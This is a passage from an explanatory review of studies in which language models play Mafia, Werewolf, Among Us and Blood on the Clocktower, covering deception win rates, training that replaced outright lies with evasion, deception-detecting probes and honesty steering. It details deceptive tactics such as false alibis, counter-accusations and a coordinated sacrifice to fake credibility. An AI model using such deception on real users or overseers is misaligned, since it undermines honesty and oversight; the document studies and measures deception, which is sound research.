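| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
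| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 56.0% | 22.6% |

DeepSeek V3.1 won most often as the mafioso, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.1 could be due to chance. Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was easily the best villager, voting correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a generally much more capable model, voted correctly only 50.6% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Yet it was one of the better mafiosi, so a model that deceives well does not necessarily detect deception well.

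In one game, GPT-5 Mini, playing the detective, immediately named the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it leaned towards believing this, but then voted against the detective.

GPT-5 Mini was the best detective, probably because it revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games. In 69.9% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed that it was the detective, so a mafioso playing against it often had no accusation to answer.

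When a detective did accuse them, mafiosi almost always accused the detective in return, whether they went on to win or lose. In one game, DeepSeek V3.1 did this cleverly by claiming to be the detective and saying it had investigated Diana and found her to be a villager. Diana knew she was a villager, so she believed DeepSeek was the detective and voted out the real one. But the claim was no evidence of that, because a lone mafioso knows everyone else is innocent and can always invent a correct result.

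To test the formula, Costa and Vicente fitted the scores on four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest. The formula's squared error was 76.6% lower than that of a constant 50% prediction. That baseline is easy to beat, because mafiosi won only 35.4% of all games, but the formula still seems to capture much of what happened. Its largest errors came where it predicted that the mafioso would probably win.

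The name "detection" is slightly misleading because a villager with a high v responds strongly to whichever player makes the better case, who may be the mafioso. If the mafioso's score is half a point higher than the detective's, raising v from 1 to 2 increases the mafioso's chance of winning from 62% to 73%.

The ranking of deceivers also depends on the set-up. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of roughly 800 words with one of 12, the models' new deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the old ones. Speaking order mattered too, with mafiosi winning 41.5% of the games in which they spoke last. A mafioso in the standard game writes only two short messages, so it has little opportunity to contradict itself.

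### What a wolf's win rate measures

In Mini-Mafia, a deceiver's win rate depended heavily on its opponents. DeepSeek V3.1 won 58 of 100 games as the mafioso when GPT-4.1 Mini played both the detective and the villager, but 20 of 100 when Grok 3 Mini played both roles. Averaged over all ten mafiosi, the win rate ranged from 8.8% against Grok 3 Mini to 48.6% against Mistral 7B. That 40-point difference between opponents is twice as large as the difference between the best and worst mafiosi.

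Against Mistral 7B, the mafiosi did about as well as they would have if the villager had tossed a coin, so the average mafioso may have deceived nobody. A win rate can therefore make a model look like a skilled liar when the other side failed to use the information it had.

The rules also affect how often the wolves win. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under each of several rule sets. Under the standard rules, the wolves won 26.6% of the games. The village had found a strong strategy in which the Seer revealed itself at once and the Doctor protected it every night.

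The researchers then stopped the Doctor from protecting itself or protecting the same player two nights in a row. They also changed the rules so that tied votes removed nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The wolves' win rate rose to 43.3%, with the same model still playing every seat.

Even 43.3% is low compared with the roughly 77% of games that two wolves among eight players would win if the Doctor never saved anyone and each day's vote removed a random player. Gemini 3 Pro's villages therefore did much better than random voting would, and its wolves faced fairly capable opponents.

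The villagers in *CaM-Wolf* (2026) seem to have been weaker. Wolves won notably more often than villagers with every language model tested, and the study attributes this mainly to the agents' difficulty in judging incomplete information.

A village's results can also be misleading. Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that when every visible clue points to a single hidden side, a model can score well by relying on familiar patterns of language, without working out what its opponents want. Mittal therefore added a third party, a Jester.

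### Leaderboards for each role

Having models play many games in every role, with different teammates and opponents, can keep a single weak opponent from distorting the results. Game Arena ran 31,472 Werewolf games between eight models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then estimated how much each model contributed to its team's result as a Werewolf, Seer, Doctor or Villager. A model's ordinary win rate would also depend on how often it drew an easier role.

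Gemini 3 Pro came first, with a rating of 0.10% on a scale where zero is break-even, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at −0.36%. GPT-5.2 scored −1.12% and Claude Opus 4.5 −1.31%, while GPT-5 Mini came last at −6.78%. Both Gemini models contributed positively as wolves and on the village side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast contributed negatively as the Seer, perhaps because they struggled to share what they knew without drawing suspicion. GPT-5 Mini contributed strongly negatively in every role, although it had been the best detective in Mini-Mafia, where the detective's only job is to reveal one fact.

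*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's Werewolf benchmark partly as a safe way to test how well models deceive and notice manipulation. The ratings suit this purpose better than raw win rates do, but they still measure how much a model helps the wolves win. A wolf might help by choosing the right victim at night, without misleading anyone during the day. Google's models also came first on Google's own platform, but the scores depend only on who won, and others can check them against the published game records.

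Foaster gives each model separate Elo ratings as a wolf and as a villager, as researchers have also done for Among Us. Its first seven models each played ten matches against every other. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, which would be 58 of 60. This is a far larger lead than any in Game Arena. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5, as a wolf, manipulated the village equally often on the first and second days. To win so often, GPT-5 must have been good in both roles. But the field included much weaker players such as GPT-OSS-120B, and beating them shows less about its skill as a liar than beating a strong village would.

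### Comparing models with people

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) tried to measure how well models deceive compared with people, which a leaderboard of models doesn't show. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, they compared 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. They removed the revealed roles from the transcripts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the two mafiosi in each game.

GPT-4 Turbo correctly named at least one hidden killer in 52.3% of the transcripts from GPT-4o's games and 58.6% of those from human games. Random guessing would have succeeded 37.8% and 40.3% of the time, respectively. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models blended in better than people and so deceived more effectively.

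The evidence for this is weak. The six-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about seven points even if we treat all the transcripts as independent. They aren't independent, because the researchers tested each game again after every day of play. On the fourth day, GPT-4 Turbo did better on GPT-4o's games than on the human ones, though only 17 games lasted that long.

The transcripts also differed in message length, which averaged 110 words in GPT-4o's games and 6 words in the human games. This difference could make one kind of transcript easier for a detector to analyse, regardless of how well the players lied. The people and models never played each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have fooled human villagers.

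A detector that identifies wolves may not be detecting lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf games that models played in Chinese, points out that a Seer talks about investigations because of its role. A program could tell the two sides apart by such topics alone. The study therefore compares only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers and adjusts for the model and the length of its messages. Five judges still told the two groups apart more often than chance, but the study did not trace this to any mechanism specific to deception.

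### Training models on social games

By late 2026, researchers were training models directly on the results of hidden-role games. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, mainly trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used three games:

- **Werewolves:** two wolves face a Seer, a Witch and two plain villagers.
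- **Undercover:** two players have a slightly different secret word from the other four, and everyone describes their word without naming it.
- **Insider:** one player secretly knows a word that the others are trying to guess by asking questions, and must not let them find out who it is.

They kept three other games for testing. In Spyfall and Chameleon, the hidden player has to pretend to know a secret that everyone else knows. In Resistance, two spies try to sabotage missions without revealing themselves.

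Training had two stages. The researchers first trained the model to imitate turns from games that GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B had won. They then used reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B took one seat, frozen copies of the model from the first stage played its teammates, and the much stronger Gemma-3-27B played the other side. Each starting position was played out eight times, and the reward depended on the result:

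advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average and standard deviation cover the eight games from the same position. If the model's side won two of the eight, every turn the model took in those two games would get an advantage of about 1.7, and every turn it took in the six losses would get about −0.6. Training makes turns with positive advantages more likely. Nobody told the model which statements had helped, and the reward did not distinguish honest statements from lies.

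On the three training games, Qwen3-4B's win rate against Gemma-3-27B rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after reinforcement learning. On the other three games, it rose from 39% to 40% and then to 54%. Giving the untrained model a strategy guide written by GPT-5 for each game added only about 6 points on average.

The gains against Gemma-3-27B came from both sides. The results were different when He and colleagues tested the model against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never played in training. The table covers all six games.

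| Side played by Qwen3-4B | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden | Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped the majority side about equally against Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. It made the hidden side much better against Gemma-3-27B but no better against Qwen3.8-27B. He et al. suggest that the model learned forms of deception suited to its training opponent. This seems likely, and it is another case where a high win rate as the deceiver partly reflects a particular opponent's weaknesses.

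Some of the hidden side's improvement also had little to do with talking. Resistance spies sabotaged 64% of their missions after imitation learning and 98% after reinforcement learning. Caught Chameleons could still win by guessing the secret word, and their success rate rose from 78% to 92%.

The majority side mostly learned to coordinate. In Werewolves, Seers revealed their investigations more often, and all the villagers voted together in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. Part of this was copying. In one game, three villagers repeated their Seer's speech almost word for word. One of them, Shirley, referred to herself in the third person when she repeated the complaint that two players were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", but the village still voted out a werewolf.

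*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also found that a trained village did well against unfamiliar opponents, winning 96% of games against wolves played by Qwen3-4B and 72% against wolves played by Kimi K2.5. A wolf that often beats an ordinary village may therefore lose most of its games against a trained one.

The 54% that He and colleagues report for the unfamiliar games is probably optimistic, because they chose the point in training at which the model did best on those games. With more training, it fell to 45%, while the result on the training games kept rising. A second run of the same method reached only 38% after the same amount of training, close to the untrained model's result. Ten runs with a lighter version averaged 46%, so the improvement seems real but smaller.

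Training also changed how the hidden side deceived. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could see every player's role, labelled the speeches. The share in which hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% after reinforcement learning. Statements of fact they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%, in a count that excludes Undercover. Other players can check a false claim about a vote, but they can't easily disprove a claim to find someone suspicious. A test that counted only false factual claims would have rated the model more honest after reinforcement learning.

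He and colleagues found a similar change outside the games with AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has an incentive to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. The untrained model told outright lies in 62% of the dialogues. This fell to 47% after imitation and 31% after the longest reinforcement learning. Partial lies, in which the model concealed something or equivocated, rose from 27% after imitation to 45% after the longest reinforcement learning. The share of truthful dialogues barely changed between those stages, from 26% to 24%, so reinforcement learning had mostly replaced outright lies with evasion.

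## Impostors in text versions of Among Us

A werewolf lies mainly about its role, which ordinary villagers cannot see. An impostor in Among Us also has to lie about where it went and what it did there, which other players may have seen. Researchers can also check these lies against the program's record of every move. But an impostor can also win by killing quietly and staying out of sight, so its win rate is an even less direct measure of deception than a werewolf's.

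### Rooms, tasks and witnesses

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) put five crewmates and two impostors on a spaceship with 14 rooms. At each step, a player receives from the harness its current room, the other players there, the movements it has seen and its available actions. Each task belongs to a particular room. Impostors can kill, pretend to do tasks and escape through vents, which are passages that only they can use.

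A player can start a meeting by reporting a body or by pressing the emergency button in the cafeteria. The survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win if they kill until they match the crewmates in number, or if the crew hasn't won after 50 steps.

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) chose Among Us over Werewolf largely because researchers can compare every alibi with the movement records. For example, an impostor might kill a crewmate in Electrical, take a vent to Security, and say at the meeting that it was fixing the wiring in Security the whole time. A crewmate who was in Security a moment earlier would know this is false, and another who saw the impostor enter Electrical would have good reason to doubt it. The impostor could instead say truthfully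 that it was in Security just before the meeting, and leave out Electrical.

Models sometimes give false alibis because they forget where they have been, not because they are lying. When Mirakhor's agents kept notes in their own words, as they do in the original harness, they made false claims about their own movements at a rate of 64.5% per meeting. With no notes, the rate was 59.8%. Giving them a fixed form for recording the rooms they had visited cut the rate to 7.8%.

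### Letting the role produce the deception

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso wanted to study deception that a model works out for itself. In their slides for the NeurIPS conference, they argue that most other tests either use text the model didn't write or pressure it into lying with a particular situation or persona. An earlier text version of Among Us had given GPT-4 deceptive personalities and worked examples. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso removed both and gave the models only the rules and their roles.

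The impostor's instructions name its partner, list some tasks it can fake and tell it to eliminate the crewmates. They also tell it "You must craft your speech carefully", because everyone will vote on who the impostor is. A model that understands the game needs little more encouragement to lie, even though these words don't order it to. In *QUACK* (2026), a similar game in which ducks are the impostors and geese are the crew, the instructions go further and tell the ducks to build a cover story and to mix real information with "strategically omitted details".

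Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, came up with several tactics without such advice. As an impostor, it wrote in its private reasoning that commenting on other players' movements might turn suspicion on them. It then told the meeting that Player 2 had gone to Weapons and "seemed to disappear", which may well have been true. In another case, it killed a crewmate and then pressed the emergency button, reasoning that a meeting would draw attention away from it.

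Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured lying separately from deception, which also includes true statements and actions meant to mislead. They ran 400 games between Llama 3.3 and Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, and had GPT-4o-mini score every step for both lying and deception. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth, apparently to gain trust. But GPT-4o-mini knew each player's role when scoring, so it may have judged the same remark more harshly when an impostor made it.

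### Deception Elo

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave each model one rating for its games as an impostor, called Deception Elo, and another for its games as a crewmate, called Detection Elo. They used the standard Elo formula, treating each impostor as if it had played one opponent with the crewmates' average rating. An impostor rated 100 points above that average gains about 12 points if the impostors win and loses about 20 if they don't.

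Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with players drawn at random from 18 models. Each model won between about 35% and 60% of its games. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others. As crewmates, they were not much better than smaller models or models without such training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier models were getting better at deception but not at detecting it.

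The way the ratings work may explain part of this difference. An impostor shares its result with one partner and a crewmate with four, so a skilled crewmate has less influence on who wins, and its rating tends to stay closer to the average. Consistent with this, the detection ratings cover only about half the range of the deception ratings. A strong model could therefore look better at deceiving than at detecting even if it were equally good at both.

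### Did the impostors change anyone's mind?

Mirakhor tested how closely win-based ratings follow deception. In 8,718 games with 21 models, the harness asked each player before and after every meeting how likely each of the others was to be an impostor. It then calculated the impostor's "deceptive efficacy":

ΔS = average of (suspicion before the meeting − suspicion after it)

The average covers the surviving crewmates. If their suspicion of an impostor falls from 40% to 30%, the impostor scores +0.10.

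When the models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative average scores, ranging from −0.005 to −0.167. The typical impostor was more suspected after a meeting than before it. In games between different models, impostor ratings correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22) and more strongly with a measure that combined kills and survival (0.47). Crewmate ratings correlated strongly with how accurately a model identified the impostors (0.81).

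Impostors also won much more often in pairs than alone. In the games between copies, a single impostor won about 7% of the time, while pairs won 35% against five crewmates and 54% against four.

Mirakhor concludes that the impostors won without successfully deceiving anyone, but this goes too far. Discussion brings out evidence, so suspicion of a guilty player should usually rise even if that player lies well. Suppose a witness's report would have raised suspicion from 30% to 90%, but a false alibi kept it at 60%. The alibi worked, yet the impostor scores −0.30. A fairer test would compare the crewmates' beliefs with what they would have believed if the impostor had said nothing.

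Mirakhor's harness may also have made lying harder, because it checked claims about locations against the movement records and could insert "LIE DETECTED" into a listener's prompt. Even so, the weak correlation is a good reason not to treat Deception Elo as a measure of how well a model lies.

### Reading deception from activations

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked for deception inside the models. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

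score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until deceptive examples score high and honest ones score low.

The probes read a middle layer of Phi-4, where h contains 5,120 numbers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained them on four kinds of data:

- correct and incorrect answers to factual questions;
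- the same questions, with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest;
- contrasting honest and dishonest examples from earlier research, called RepEng;
- turns from the Among Us games.

They evaluated the probes with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

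The RepEng probe was not trained on Among Us, but it scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. The probe trained on the game scored 1.00 for deception but only 0.86 for lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that impostors don't lie on every turn, so training on the game gives a clearer signal for deception than for lying.

The RepEng probe's ability to detect deception depended on how much text it had to work with:

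| Text included | All actions | Speech only |
|---|---|---|
| The action or speech alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Also the private reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Also the current state of the game | 0.938 | 0.967 |
| Also the main instructions, which state the role | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The low score for actions alone isn't surprising, because 77% of the actions were not speech. A move from Electrical to Storage looks the same whether a crewmate or an impostor makes it. The perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they seem, because the text includes a sentence telling the player that it is an impostor.

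The most striking result is 0.984 for speech alone. But the deception labels were almost the same as the players' roles, so the probe may have learned to recognise how impostors talk, whether or not a particular remark was deceptive. If Phi-4 received only the speech, as the description of the test suggests, its activations couldn't reflect the instructions or reasoning behind it. In that case, the probe must have identified impostors by their wording, and an ordinary text classifier might have done just as well.

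Individual scores show that the probe reacted to signs of deceptive planning, but also to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion", which crewmates need to do their job.

The probes failed on the plain factual questions, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think this is because the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. When they gave Phi-4 the start of a false claim about what happens if you cross your eyes for too long, it said the eyes would get tired and sore rather than stuck. This fits the idea that the probes respond to dishonest intent rather than false content, though the two kinds of text also differ in other ways.

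In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem with the labels by training probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Their many sources of examples included games from the same harness. Their definition leaves out misleading truths, such as the remark about Player 2, but it doesn't treat everything an impostor says as deceptive. Such a probe wouldn't necessarily catch a model deceiving its overseers.

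### Features for honesty

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features. Another program describes each feature from the text that activates it most strongly. Other researchers later applied sparse autoencoders to Diplomacy transcripts.

The researchers picked the ten features of Llama 3.3 that best separated honest from dishonest answers to the factual questions, then tested whether these features also distinguished impostors from crewmates. A feature described as promoting honesty scored 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. Most of the others scored much lower, several of them exactly 0.5. Picking the best two of ten after seeing the results makes the method look better than it would if the features had to be chosen in advance.

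One feature, described as "contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness", scored 0.182, which means it was more active for crewmates than for impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to text that analyses deception, which makes sense because crewmates spend meetings trying to identify who is lying.

They then tried to make the impostors more honest through steering, which here meant strengthening the best features while the model was running. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering produced nonsense, including the slogan "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY".

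A later attempt with the same model worked much better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered only the two impostors towards honesty. The crew's win rate rose from about 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with another. Neither method measurably reduced the model's general abilities, so the impostors plausibly lost because they were more honest. The win rates don't show how the steered impostors' behaviour changed, though. They might have confessed or killed less often.

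### Evasion in 1,100 games

Milkowski and Weninger studied what impostors say, not how often they win. They ran 100 games in each of 11 set-ups, with four to eight players and up to three impostors. Llama 3.2 played every role. Its text-only versions have at most 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Each meeting had three rounds of discussion, and Google's Gemini labelled the results.

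Of the utterances that Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment. The rest were missing or unclear. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents preferred ambiguity to outright lies.

The low rate of falsification may simply show that Llama 3.2 rarely described its movements and so had few chances to lie about them, rather than that it avoided lying. In the same study, about 98% of all the meeting talk, when classified by purpose, consisted of directives such as "Let's all check Electrical next." Only 1.7% of the impostors' utterances mainly asserted a fact, compared with 0.5% of the crewmates'.

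The equivocation label doesn't seem specific to deception either. Milkowski and Weninger also applied it to crewmates, and it was by far the most common label for both roles. A crewmate has no reason to hide its role, so much of what Gemini labeled equivocation was probably ordinary vagueness. To measure deceptive evasion, we would need to know how much vaguer the impostors were than crewmates with the same information.

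The checks on Gemini's labels provide almost no evidence of how well it recognises lies. Gemini agreed with human annotators on 86% of a random sample of 50 utterances, while two humans agreed with each other on 73%. But if only about 2% of utterances were falsifications, such a sample would contain about one. The paper's account of the labelling also doesn't mention giving Gemini the movement records, which it would need to distinguish a convincing false alibi from a true one.

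Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive under suspicion. But games with more ejections generally have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind. Since most of the talk was vague, the number of vague remarks would rise even if no player changed its behaviour. Comparing the share of an impostor's remarks that were vague before and after an accusation would give better evidence.

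None of the three kinds of deception predicted which side won. The estimated effect of equivocation was close to zero (odds ratio 1.00, p = 0.82). The odds ratio for falsification was 0.82, but there were too few cases to rule out that it helped or hurt. Ejections and the number of impostors mattered much more, while discussion length made almost no difference.

The impostors won most of these games, perhaps because the crewmates were poor at catching them. In Mirakhor's tests of 21 models, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had the weakest crews. They won only 40% of their games against impostors played by the same model, and an impostor doesn't need a good story to beat a crew that weak.

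### Deception by movement in Minecraft

Text games leave out most of what human players see. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MineAmongUs, a three-dimensional version built inside the video game Minecraft. Two impostors and six crewmates see the world as images and control their characters by writing short programs. An impostor can follow a victim, wait until nobody is watching, run away after a kill, or stand at a workstation and pretend to do a task.

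Two of the researchers studied 48 games and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 physical and 12 spoken. They used a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, as a judge to label the remaining games. Its labels agreed with the two researchers' labels nearly as well as the researchers' labels agreed with each other. For most physical acts, the impostor also wrote a private line explaining the act's purpose, which helped the judge distinguish a fake task from aimless walking.

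The agents couldn't play from images alone. Impostors that could see only what was in front of them made no kills in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave both sides a written map with every player's last known position. This makes the game less realistic, because an impostor with such a map doesn't have to work out where possible witnesses are.

The impostors' memory, planning, reflection after meetings and instructions varied across 192 games. Half of the impostor set-ups included advice on how to deceive, with worked examples, but this made no clear difference to the win rate. Changing the crewmates' memory and planning sometimes had a large effect. With GPT-4.1-mini on both sides, it cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. A model's score as a deceiver can therefore depend heavily on its opponents' harness.

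Impostors won more often in games where they killed without witnesses (a correlation of 0.43) and fled afterwards (0.41). Fabricating alibis had almost no correlation with winning (−0.02). Ahn and colleagues conclude that physical deception contributed more to winning than speech did. But impostors win mainly by killing, and both of these physical acts require a kill. The correlations may therefore reflect how many crewmates an impostor killed more than how well it deceived the others.

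Ahn and colleagues also ran 1,152 games in which 12 models played against each other. Gemini 3 Flash was the best impostor, winning 70.8% of its games, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 66.7%. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B won only 36.5%. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates (a correlation of 0.71), unlike in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games. One reason may be that a single model controlled all six crewmates in Ahn and colleagues' games, so a good detector didn't have to rely on weaker teammates.

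The three best impostor models faked tasks 12.6 times per game on average, compared with 1.9 for the three worst. Across these six models, faking tasks correlated with win rate more strongly than any other act did (0.72). This is weak evidence that faking tasks helps, because a correlation that high arises by chance about one time in ten with only six models, and picking the best and worst models inflates it. In the earlier 192 games, impostors who faked more tasks didn't win more often (correlation −0.07). Better impostors may also survive longer and so have more time to fake tasks.

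Kimi K2.5 relied more on speech. False claims made up 43% of its deceptive acts, compared with 29% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an even higher share, 51%, but won less than half of its games, so frequent lying is not enough to win.

### Do the impostors lie outright?

The studies seem to disagree completely about how often impostors make false claims:

| Study | Impostors | What the researchers counted | Result |
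|---|---|---|---|
| Milkowski and Weninger | Llama 3.2 | Kinds of deceptive utterance | 2.2% falsification, 91.2% equivocation |
| Mirakhor | Several models | Impostor utterances with a deceptive alibi | 17.8%, or 54.6% with extra help |
| Ahn and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B | Kinds of deceptive spoken act in 192 games | 92% falsification, 1% equivocation |

The percentages in the last row come from adding up the published counts, which include 4,124 acts of falsification among 4,492 spoken acts.

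Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Ahn and colleagues count every counter-accusation as falsification, and counter-accusations make up 36% of the spoken acts. An impostor who calls an innocent player suspicious is misleading the others, but another annotator might class the remark as a vague opinion. Ahn and colleagues also place hedged speech under concealment, which leaves little room for equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger might count a remark such as "Let's all stay alert" as equivocation, while Ahn and colleagues might not count it as deceptive at all.

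Impostors still lied often by a stricter count. In the 192 Minecraft games, they fabricated 692 alibis and gave 369 false eyewitness reports, or about five or six of these per game. Together these make up 24% of their deceptive spoken acts. Some may be mistakes about what happened, but the map and position records should make such mistakes less common than in the original text game.

The harness also affects how often impostors lie. In Mirakhor's version, the program prepares a false alibi after each kill and offers the impostor a choice of three cover stories. A filter then rejects remarks that reveal the murder or mention impossible movements. The share of impostor utterances containing a deceptive alibi was three times as high with the filter on as with it off. Models will therefore use a lie prepared for them, but the rate without the filter is closer to what they do when they have to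 invent their own.

The studies therefore mostly tested different models and counted different things. Most likely, capable models lie outright when they play impostors, and Llama 3.2 mostly made vague suggestions whatever its role. The 91.2% figure is not evidence that language models in general avoid direct lies.

To test this properly, researchers could run weak and strong models in the same harness and compare every claim about a location with the movement records. *QUACK* already extracts such claims from what players say so that a program can check them. The researchers would also need to check the crewmates' claims. If 10% of crewmates' claims about their own locations are false, compared with 30% of impostors' claims, bad memory could explain about a third of the impostors' false alibis.

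## Teams of liars in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf in which several liars have to support one story, whereas an impostor in Among Us needs an alibi only for itself. The story also has to fit reports from players who each learn different things. In games from late 2026, teams of language models carried out plans that depended on what the other side would find out the next day. Older models given the same task barely worked together.

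### What the game adds

The evil team consists of a Demon and one or more minions, who know each other from the start. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills someone. The good team wins if it executes the Demon, and the evil team wins if the Demon is one of the last two players alive.

Every player has a different role. The experiments described here use roles from Trouble Brewing, a standard set of 22 that includes these:

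| Role | Side | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Good | Learns on the first night that one of two players is a particular minion |
| Empath | Good | Learns each night how many of its two living neighbours are evil |
| Undertaker | Good | Learns the true role of the player the village has just executed |
| Saint | Good | Loses the game for its own team if the village executes it |
| Baron | Evil | Adds extra good roles with a handicap, such as the Saint, before play starts |
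| Scarlet Woman | Evil | Becomes the Demon if the Demon dies while at least five players are alive |
| Spy | Evil | Sees every player's role |

Unlike Werewolf, Blood on the Clocktower has no plain villagers, so every liar has to claim a power and often has to invent results for it. A Demon posing as the Empath must say each morning how many of its two neighbours are evil. If it says none and the Undertaker later identifies one of them as the Baron, the Demon has to explain the mistake. To help it bluff, the Demon learns three good roles that nobody holds and can safely claim one of them.

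Honest players can also be wrong. *GOTW Blood On the Clocktower* (2026), a post on a Miami University tabletop blog, calls drunkenness and poisoning the game's special attraction because affected players don't know that their power has failed. The Fortune Teller, who chooses two players each night and learns whether either is the Demon, can also be misled. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains that one player besides the Demon registers as a Demon to the Fortune Teller for the whole game. Two honest players can therefore contradict each other, and a liar whose story is contradicted can blame poison.

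Players can talk in private as well as in public, so the evil team can agree on a story. Dead players stay in the discussion and keep one last vote, so a killed witness can still share what it knows, and a minion the village has executed can still support the Demon.

### Patel's ranking

In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ranked models using 386 games. In each game, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another made up the evil team. Patel spent about $20,000 on model use to build the harness and run the games.

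OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Patel says Astra wins about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. The Elo formula gives the same figure for a 430-point gap, so it may be a prediction based on all the games rather than a count of matches between the two.

*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language article on the benchmark, reports an even faster improvement within OpenAI's models. Astra was 580 points above GPT-5.4, released in March, which corresponds to Astra winning about 97% of games against it. GPT-5.4 was therefore about 150 points below Opus 4.6.

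These ratings combine a model's results as a liar with its results as a detector of lies. A model that won 99% of its games as good and 85% as evil would average 92%, the same as one that won 92% on each side. According to Blanco, OpenAI's lead comes from playing on the good side, because its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost level when they play evil. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that Astra lies much better than its closest rivals, even though the benchmark's title emphasises lying.

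Patel attributes the progress during 2026 to better long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning. That is plausible, but models could also win more by understanding the rules better, and the rules are complicated enough for this to matter a lot. The transcripts are better evidence of planning than the wins are, and Patel describes two games in some detail.

### The Demon who accused a teammate

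In one game, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good team. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, and one of its minions was the Baron. The Baron's power had taken effect before play started, so the evil team would lose little if the Baron died.

The Baron saw this and privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. "I'm expendable," it wrote, "especially if an Undertaker can see Baron." The Demon made the accusation and the village executed the Baron. A real Undertaker then learned the dead player's role and announced it, and said the supposed Investigator's information must have been genuine. The Demon became the most trusted player in the game, and the evil team won.

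The plan covered about one full day and night. It needed a vote, a power that would work after the vote, and a public announcement by an opposing player, and the Baron anticipated all three. The Baron didn't know whether the game had an Undertaker, but the accusation could have earned the Demon some trust even without one. Kimi K2 also voted against its own partners in Werewolf, but Astra's team used the sacrifice to make a specific false claim look true.

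The village gave this evidence too much weight. Suppose it had started with a 60% belief that the player was really the Investigator and a 40% belief that the player was evil. A real Investigator knows only that one of two players is the minion, so executing one of them finds the minion half the time. If evil players use such a bluff to accuse a teammate 10% of the time, the Undertaker's report should raise the village's belief from 60% to 88%:

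(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

If evil players make this sacrifice half the time, the report should leave the belief at 60%. The right amount of trust depends on that rate, which a village that has never played the opponent can only guess.

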